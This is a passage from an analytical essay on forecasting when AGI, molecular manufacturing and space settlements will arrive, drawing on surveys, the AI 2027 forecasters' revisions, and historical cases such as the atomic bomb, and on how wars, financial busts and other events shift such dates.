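The mean summarizes such lopsided forecasts poorly because a few very late answers pull it up. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups, including the hundred most cited AI researchers, for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000. The median answer in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, their report on the survey, was 2040, while the mean was 2081.

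A detailed scenario tends to be fast because it follows the mode. Its writer picks the most likely next event each time, which leaves out delays that are individually unlikely, though some of them will probably happen. Another commenter on Ord's essay compared this to a project that would take four months if every listed step went to plan, but that an experienced person expects to take six. *AI 2027* is a scenario of this kind. When it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027, but his median had already moved to 2028, and most of the other authors had later medians. One of them, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

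Many readers took the title as a prediction anyway. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responded that the *Guardian* and others had compared the mode of the old forecast with a new model's output, which came from Lifland's settings instead of Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

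Commenters still disagree about the choice of year. One argued that a date of 2028 to 2030 would have kept the scenario relevant for longer, because people will mock its authors if 2027 passes uneventfully. Another thought it prudent to use an early date when warning about a serious danger, even if the danger has less than a 50% chance of arriving by then. Both considerations seem sound, and a range of dates would have addressed both better than any single year.

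### Metaculus and the researcher surveys

On the forecasting website Metaculus, users' average estimate of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to a graph by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Ord reproduces. About 40 years of that drop came from forecasters moving their predicted date earlier, and the rest came from the passage of time.

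Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction but less far. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The questions were nearly identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so new wording can explain little of the change in the answers. Researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, the median date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wait therefore shrank from 38 years to 24 between the two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT was released.

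But small differences in a question can shift the forecast date more than a year of progress does. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. That is almost seventy years later than the median date for machines being able to do every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks. According to the review, researchers who are optimistic about AI may also be more likely to take part in surveys.

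Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that to produce a single curve, analysts must fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and that both steps involve judgement. Three points provide little information about the far end of a long tail, so the fitted curve in that region partly reflects the analyst's choice of shape.

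*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports more recent survey results, from April and May 2026. They come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, including superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

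The "if" matters because half of an 80% chance is only 40%, so these experts together considered AGI by 2050 less likely than not. Multiplying the other figures by 80% gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, with an overall median of around 2057. These results are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different experts.

### How two forecasters changed their minds

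In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project reconstructed how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI had changed over the years. The last row of the table adds their April 2026 revisions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
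| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The earliest figures are rough. Lifland inferred the 2070 figure from Kokotajlo's 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the 2030 figure was originally a forecast of a "point of no return". Even so, Kokotajlo's median moved by about forty years in less than three, and Lifland's moved by 29 years in about four. These changes are as large as the shifts Turchin warned about, and both forecasters followed the subject closely.

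Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland corrected errors in the earlier model and took account of evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind *AI 2027*. In December they released a new model. Kokotajlo's median date for its Automated Coder milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

A forecast can be sound even if its date keeps moving later. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already. Its median arrival date is always about six and a half years away, so the date moves a year later with each year that passes without an arrival. But if forecasters can predict which way they will revise a probability, they should revise it now. The long run of earlier and earlier dates on Metaculus and in the researcher surveys suggests that many people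 were too slow to do this.

Three months after the new model came out, the forecasts reversed direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasts relied heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR had released a new version of the test, and the newest AI models had stayed on its fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

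Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon needed for the Automated Coder, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. This threefold reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at the new pace. On a simple exponential trend, the lower requirement accounts for roughly a third of the change in his date.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasting method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo still saw only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

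The November move to 2027 came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues supported the new date with several calculations. Among the simulated futures in their model that matched their reading of METR's findings, the median was February 2027. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September. Extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.

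The small spread of about sixteen months is less reassuring than it looks, because most of these calculations rely on evidence about the same company over the same few months. If that evidence were misleading, most of the dates would be wrong.

### Unclear thresholds and imperfect measures

Some forecasts are too vague to be right or wrong. On 8 October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the latest annual *State of AI Report*, with nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last was "AGI 2027", but the report did not define AGI. The blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score it. The report's scoring is otherwise unusually strict, because a prediction counts as correct only if every part of it comes true. Of the previous year's ten predictions, the report rated two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

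Company forecasts have the same problem. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the company's "powerful AI" in observable terms before it could test the prediction. It argued that AI was unlikely to reach that level by early 2027.

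Ord thinks vague terms such as AGI can still be useful. Hikers looking up at a mountain can plan for the stretch inside a cloud, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it. Similarly, the term AGI is most useful when the technology is far off and least useful near the threshold, where AI may now be. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already counted as AGI.

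In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a commenter objected that Ord's own thresholds are no better, since people could argue for years over whether AI can take over the world. Ord replied that precise definitions have a different problem. The year in which AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs is easier to check, but it may depend on a few jobs that society reserves for humans for legal or personal reasons. A planner who wants a deadline for making AI safe would then need another forecast to connect that year with the danger.

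People can disagree about whether a threshold has been met even when it is precisely defined. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as AI progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read the policy alongside METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had probably already met the threshold.

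Forecasters usually track progress with something easier to measure than the threshold itself, but progress on that measure may not match progress toward the threshold. This was one reason Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave the time horizon less weight in August. Nobody knew which time horizon would allow a company to do without programmers, or whether any finite one would. The time horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. In early 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time on programming tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, it predicted a time horizon of only hours or days. Full automation of programming looks either very near or some distance away, depending on which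 of these figures a forecaster extrapolates.

The blog Second Thoughts made a related criticism of the estimate that events were moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. It pointed out that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores, data-centre construction and similar measures. The forecasters themselves put the speed-up that AI gave to researchers, which drives the whole scenario, at only 17% of its predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, because customers have to find the product worth buying, but it measures general usefulness more than usefulness for AI research.

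### Models, obstacles and assumptions

Two forecasters can put the same data into different models and get dates years apart. The most important example is how strong they assume feedback to be. People strongly disagree about whether growth in the time horizon will itself accelerate, which was the other reason for giving the time horizon less weight. Smaller choices also matter. In the AI Futures Project's model, training data automatically keeps up with better algorithms. Until August, the model also ignored the time needed to retrain a system after each improvement, which made the last stretch to superintelligence look too fast. It still leaves out automated chip design and production, which makes that stretch look too slow.

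The forecast can even depend on how someone gets a date from the model. Setting every input to its median value can give a significantly different date from the median over thousands of runs with randomly chosen inputs. The newspapers that wrote about Kokotajlo's supposed delay used the date from the median inputs.

Some forecasters adjust their models' results to account for what the models leave out. The model that accompanied *AI 2027* gave a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland chose a later personal forecast of 2030 to allow for "unknown unknowns", and by August 2026 considered it the better of the two. Brendan Halstead found the newer model overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. One possible obstacle was that AI systems might remain too unreliable or badly aligned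 for companies to trust them with all their coding, however good their technical skills became.

But allowing extra time for surprises is only right if most surprises are delays, and progress can also be faster than expected. The forecasters who added time in August were surprised in November by how fast AI was already moving. Todd (2026) describes a similar mistake in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

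Other errors arise when readers misinterpret a forecast. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project did not make clear whether its dates accounted for possible government intervention. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead then decided that all their dates would assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. A reader who misses this assumption will mistake the dates for predictions of what will happen.

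Allowing for a government slowdown can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if development continues at full speed, and there is a 30% chance that governments slow development enough to rule that out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the milestone will probably arrive after 2027. If governments slow development because the full-speed forecast alarmed them, the milestone not arriving by then would not show that the forecast was wrong.

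### Ord's case for broad distributions

Ord concludes that most people should have broad AI timelines rather than short or long ones. The argument starts from the fact that well-informed people, drawing on evidence and rules of thumb from different fields, have disagreed about timelines for years. Anyone whose distribution covers only a few years must believe that nearly all of the others are mistaken, even though other people turn out to have had better judgment about half the time.

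Ord also observes that each expert's distribution is broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions had the same shape and overlapped considerably. Since then, Kokotajlo's estimate has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. Ord thinks averaging the three distributions would be a reasonable approach.

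The forecasts from spring 2026 suggest that different definitions do not explain most of the disagreement. In the LEAP survey, a system counts as AGI if it is commercially available and beats 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. TED-AI has no cost limit but must match top experts at virtually everything. Neither definition is clearly easier to satisfy, yet the LEAP experts' median for AGI was 2050 at the earliest, while Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI were about 2029 and 2033.

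A more serious objection is that some forecasters deserve more weight than others. Ord treats them as roughly equal, but their records have differed over the past two years. In October 2026, Todd compared many forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have done well.

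The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. In the LEAP survey, the experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a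 group in which half expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

These track records justify weighting forecasters unequally, but they cover benchmarks only a year or two ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that no expert has a record of predicting AGI. Forecasters who expect fast progress will also look accurate during any period of fast progress, whether or not they are right about what happens next. Unequal weighting doesn't eliminate the late dates either. If one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance by 2035 and another gives it 20%, the equal-weight average is 50%. Giving the first forecaster three times the weight raises it to 65%, which still leaves a 35% chance of a later arrival.

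One commenter on the essay largely rejected the appeal to other experts. The commenter gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and said that deferring to others widened the distribution only a little. But the commenter's own distribution was already fairly wide, since it put half the probability more than five years away.

Ord's essay also came out before METR's report. The forecast Ord used gave TED-AI a 27% chance of arriving by 2028. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before the start of 2028. The LEAP experts answered in the spring, and their dates might be earlier today. But Ord was not yet persuaded of earlier dates by the summer. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded on 2 July, lists the claim that transformative AI is likely a decade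 away.

The new evidence is a good reason to assign more probability to the next two years, but a weaker reason to rule out later decades. METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain. People who read the published part also disagree about how much of the acceleration came from AI. A distribution with a high early peak and a long tail fits this uncertainty better than one that ends in 2030, and it is still broad in Ord's sense. Ord's conclusions about how people should divide their work between early and late arrival depend on more than the forecast.

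### Molecular manufacturing

The "nanoshield" in Turchin's plan requires molecular manufacturing, which, like AI, has an uncertain arrival date. In molecular manufacturing, tiny machines build objects by guiding molecules into exact positions. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where the central machine is a general-purpose "assembler".

In October 1995 the magazine *Wired* asked five specialists when the first assembler would exist. Their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025, and Drexler's was 2015. In the following decade the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, considered molecular manufacturing almost certain by the mid-2020s. All of these dates have passed, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

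Researchers have taken some of the early steps toward molecular manufacturing. In 2017, the chemist David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that they could program to make any one of four products. That is a long way from a machine that can build almost anything, including copies of itself. AI forecasters can extrapolate from benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, but molecular manufacturing has no comparable series of measurements, so forecasters cannot estimate how much work remains or how fast it is progressing.

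Experts have also disagreed about whether Drexler's assembler is possible. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to handle individual atoms and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that the ribosomes in living cells already build proteins by positioning molecules. This example shows that some molecular machines can manufacture things, but it doesn't show how far engineers can extend the method to hard materials and arbitrary designs. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems would achieve. A forecast should therefore include some chance that the assembler never arrives, which a median date alone cannot express.

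### Self-sustaining settlements in space

A space settlement can preserve humanity after a catastrophe on Earth only if it can survive without supplies from Earth. Announced dates have often been for easier milestones, such as a first landing.

In a 1974 article in *Physics Today*, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed something more ambitious, giant rotating space habitats. He gave 1988 as the earliest date for the first, which would house 10,000 people. The largest could follow in 2008 and hold millions. No such habitat has been built. The International Space Station has been continuously occupied since November 2000, but it usually holds about seven people, who depend on regular deliveries of food and equipment.

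Forecasts of Mars landings have a similar history. Mars One, a Dutch venture, planned to land its first settlers in 2023 but went bankrupt in 2019. Elon Musk said in 2017 that SpaceX aimed to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024. In September 2024, he put the first crewed flights about four years away, compared with seven years away in 2017. SpaceX has built Starship, the very large rocket meant to carry people to Mars, but no Starship has landed there and no person has been there.

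The date for a self-sustaining city on Mars moved closer, even though the date for the easier target slipped. In 2016, Musk estimated that a city would take 40 to 100 years from the first flight, which put it in the 2060s at the earliest. By 2024, the goal was a city in about 20 years, at least fifteen years earlier than the 2016 estimate, although there was still no settlement to show how fast a city grows. In February 2026, Musk said SpaceX had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, because that might take less than ten years and a Mars city more than twenty.

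These dates were partly goals, meant to attract money and engineers, and O'Neill explicitly called his the earliest possible. A planner who treats a goal or an earliest date as a median will usually expect the settlement too soon. A planner could also expect it too late if AI takes over much of the engineering. In *AI 2027*, as Astral Codex Ten introduced it, humanity starts colonising space around 2030, soon after superintelligence arrives. On that path a settlement could come decades earlier than the record of rocket programmes suggests, but only after the AI it was supposed to offer a refuge from.

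## Events that bring dates forward or push them back

The forecasts so far mostly extend a trend, with some random variation around it, but wars, crashes and discoveries can break the trend. *Plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, which Turchin published with the map, allows for serious deviations caused by "black swans", rare shocks that nobody foresees. In one of the competing views of the future it describes, these shocks determine everything.

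An intervening event is something outside the ordinary course of research that changes a technology's arrival date or people's estimate of it. Some events change the speed of progress. If a chip shortage temporarily slows AI progress, the delay is the length of the shortage multiplied by the fraction of speed lost, so three years at half speed delay AI by a year and a half. If the speed never recovers, the delay keeps growing until the technology arrives.

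Other events cause a sudden jump in progress without changing its speed. A new algorithm can save a year of work, and a fire in a chip factory can destroy a year's output. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) shows how much less a jump matters than a lasting change of speed. If the time horizon took twice as long to double, AI would become able to complete software tasks that take a person a month 4.8 years later. If the time horizon fell by half once, the delay would be only 0.6 years, the time needed to repeat one doubling.

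Other events show that the goal is nearer or farther than people thought. These change the forecast at once, but change the arrival date only if people act on the news. Finally, an event can change what governments are willing to do, such as how much they will spend or what they will ban.

One event can move a danger and the protection against it in opposite directions or by different amounts. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 2035 and the defence against it in 2033. A war delays the technology by four years, to 2039, but also ends cooperation between the countries building the defence, which arrives eight years late, in 2041. The defence was due two years before the technology, but the war leaves the world without protection for the technology's first two years.

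### What a 3% yearly chance does to a date

In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan killing at least a hundred people within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, extended this to 36% over fifteen years by assuming a constant risk. It works out at about 3% a year. The chance of at least one event in n years, when each year has a chance p, is

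1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 3% and n at 15, that is about 37%.

Suppose each event of this kind stops work on a technology for ten years, and the technology otherwise needs exactly fifteen years of work. It has a 63% chance of arriving in year 15 without interruption, a 29% chance of arriving in year 25 after one interruption, and a 6% chance of arriving in year 35 after two. The possible interruptions don't change the median arrival date, but they delay the average by four and a half years and the date by which arrival is 90% likely by ten.

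If the arrival date was already uncertain, the median moves as well. The next table shows the earlier random walk of ten doublings with the same interruptions added.

| Chance of arrival | Without interruptions | With a 3% yearly chance of a ten-year stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | within 10½ years | within 11 years |
| 50% | within 18 years | within 23 years |
| 90% | within 32 years | within 45 years |

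The early dates barely change because few events have time to happen before them, and most of the extra delay falls on dates that were already late. A lucky discovery can't bring dates forward as far as delays can push them back, because it can't save more years than remain.

### From "moonshine" to Hiroshima

Discoveries, revised estimates and a war all moved the date of the atomic bomb. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association about splitting atoms. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved hopes of releasing nature's energy this way to be "moonshine". Accounts of the speech differ on whether Rutherford was judging only the methods and knowledge of the time or thought people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially useful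 scale.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard found the answer the next day while crossing a street in London. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron a year earlier. Szilard realised that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it would sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

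Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. Beryllium looked promising, but only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He wanted about £2,000 to test all 92 elements, but the physicists he approached had little enthusiasm. He was right about the mechanism, but neither he nor anyone else could have said how far away a bomb was.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium struck by neutrons produced much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split. Uranium was the element Szilard had been looking for to sustain a chain reaction, and that goal turned out to be far closer than most physicists had believed. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts that even then, the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed a chain reaction as a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked what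 that meant, Fermi said 10%.

The historian of science Alex Wellerstein thinks that if Hahn's group in Berlin had not discovered fission, somebody else soon would have (*A bomb without Einstein?*, 2014). He quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who believed a colleague in California was only weeks away. The discovery could also have come earlier. Hahn's group was following up experiments from around 1934 in which Fermi's team had split uranium without recognising it. If Fermi's team had recognised it, governments would have had about five years before the war to work on a bomb, instead of nine months.

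The discovery of fission did not make a bomb in 1945 inevitable either, and Wellerstein considers one by that summer unlikely without the British push. In early 1941, the American committee on uranium thought bombs were possible in theory but unlikely soon. Its British counterpart, the MAUD Committee, thought a bomb would be much easier to build, and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood this. In late 1941, Vannevar Bush, a leading American science administrator, helped transfer the work away from the American committee. The full Manhattan Project was under way by late 1942, and the first chain reaction worked on 2 December. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

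*The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that Washington would have rejected a project as expensive and difficult as the atomic bomb if it had not seemed useful in the war against Germany. Much of the urgency came from an exaggerated fear of a German bomb. Germany had only a modest research programme, and Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a uranium bomb was technically and economically out of its reach. A mistaken belief about a rival can therefore bring a date forward as much as a real rival can.

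Technical choices moved the date too. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* argues that the project lost time in 1942, when General Leslie Groves chose to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion instead of in centrifuges. The membranes for diffusion were not ready until 1944. The article's claim that six more months would certainly have solved the centrifuge's problems is too confident, since that alternative was untried. Nobody can say by how many years the war brought the date forward, but a forecast made in early 1941 from the official American assessment would have been badly wrong by the end of that year.

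### A war over Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. A war could stop its factories through bombing, sabotage, a blockade or a lack of imported parts. Insurance Journal (2026) carried an estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 11% and America's by 6.6% in the first year.

Estimates of the damage to the chip supply vary widely. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that global microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps fifteen years. The damage depends largely on whether factories elsewhere could run without Taiwanese supplies.

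Estimating how long a chip shortage would delay AI requires a model of how progress depends on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides a simple one, in which computing power improves AI directly and is also used to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If experiments are what limits research, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Twenty months without any growth in computing power would then delay every later milestone by about twenty months.

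Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model's date for AI that succeeds half the time on one-month tasks moves from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slower growth.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small language models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relationship between computing power and time horizon was roughly what their model predicts, though they don't consider this decisive. Their main assumption, that AI does not speed up AI research, is more doubtful now than when they made it. If AI labour explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, as Cotra believes, progress during a chip shortage could be faster than their model predicts.

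Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that various events would delay transformative AGI past 2042. If the world was on course for transformative AGI, they gave a 40% chance of severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would cause a long enough delay, which makes the chance of a delay from war 30%. They put the chance of a long enough delay at 30% for regulation, 10% for caution prompted by AI itself, 10% for pandemics and 5% for economic depression. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each delay gives a 38% chance of avoiding all five.

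Those figures covered two decades. If advanced AI is only three years away, a yearly risk of 3% adds up to about 9%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the yearly risk to rise as AGI approaches, because a country that fears losing its exports and military standing has a reason to attack first. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, makes a similar point, that Beijing might look for ways to slow American AI if it believed a breakthrough was near. When the LessWrong post came out, a prediction market gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post describes the first figure as a little high.

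A war that delayed AI development would not necessarily give safety researchers more time to work. If leaders recognised the importance of AI during the fighting, according to the post, there would probably be secret crash programmes, attacks on data centres and little room for safety research or agreements.

The world has already had a smaller supply shock. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. Natural gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%, and chipmakers lost access to about a third of the world's helium, which they use for cooling. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted in April that the disruption would not derail the construction of AI data centres. Electricity costs TSMC less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to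 threaten production. In November the conflict was still disrupting energy markets, but AI progress had sped up. Chipmakers' high profits protect the chip supply from rising prices, but would help little if the factories themselves were lost.

### A financial bust

AI companies need more and more money to keep expanding their computing power, and much of it is now borrowed. On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount. The Bank estimated their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments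 at more than $4 trillion. Companies in the Nasdaq index had lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November, although prices partly recovered.

The Bank did not estimate what a crash would do to AI progress. On the proportional model, a bust that halved the growth of computing power for three years would delay later milestones by eighteen months. The actual delay could be shorter, because existing data centres would remain and their spare capacity would make computing cheap for anyone who could still afford research. It could be longer if researchers left the field.

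Investors' caution might slow growth even without a crash. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in steps and check the returns before each one. Each tenfold expansion adds about a year between planning a project and seeing results, since companies must first build data centres, then power plants, then chip factories. On the 2025 trend, one company would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to about 2035. So far, investors have been bolder than this suggests. By April 2026, Epoch AI thought the whole industry's spending might soon exceed a trillion dollars a year.

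*If an AI financial bubble popped* points out that a bust could also change people's estimates of how far away advanced AI is. Forecasters should move their dates later if investors left because AI had stopped improving or customers had stopped paying. But if higher interest rates or a government debt crisis forced investors out, the crash would be weak evidence about the technology.

An American AI bust could also change who develops advanced AI. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit from such a bust in the long term. A planner who had prepared for a few American companies to develop advanced AI would then have more time, but perhaps much less influence over the developers.

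### Arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2035

Export controls can slow a rival at first and speed it up later. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which gives Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own. If, hypothetically, the controls immediately halved a rival's chip supply but made that supply grow 10% a year faster, the rival would need about seven years to reach the supply it would have had without them. After that, the controls would help it. In this example, controls that began in 2022 would have worked if advanced AI arrived in 2028, but might well have backfired if it arrived in 2035.

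White House officials considered the risk when they drafted the controls, but had an earlier arrival of AI in mind. Ord uses this example to compare arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. For 2028, he expects a world much like that of early 2026, with the same American president, leading companies and main technologies. By 2035, a burst bubble may have removed today's leading companies, and China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main source of chips. AI may have caused double-digit unemployment, which would make much stricter regulation politically possible. People who warn about AI may also have lost credibility after years without the disaster they warned of.

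Ord gives no probabilities for these changes, but the arithmetic supports the contrast. Counting from 2026, an event with a 3% yearly chance has a 6% chance of happening by 2028 and a 24% chance by 2035. With ten such independent events, the chance that at least one happens rises from 46% by 2028 to 94% by 2035, so a plan for 2035 that depends on none of them happening will almost certainly fail.

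### Whether a small disaster helps

A serious AI incident might slow development more than a war or a crash, because it could persuade governments to slow it deliberately. Some people therefore expect a survivable disaster to make the world safer. They argue that governments rarely pay to prevent something that has never happened but respond quickly to visible harm, so a small disaster may lead to measures that prevent a larger one later.

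Alarming events have prompted governments to act on risks in the past. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth. Four years later, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Governments agreed on a convention for reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986.

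Other responses increased the danger or failed to reduce it. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear arsenal in the decades after the Cuban crisis, and several of the treaties that later limited such weapons have lapsed. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The government then spent far more on biodefence, so more laboratories and more people handled dangerous germs. The FBI later concluded that the sender had been a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. *Democratising Risk* calls the risk that a response to a threat does more harm than good "response risk".

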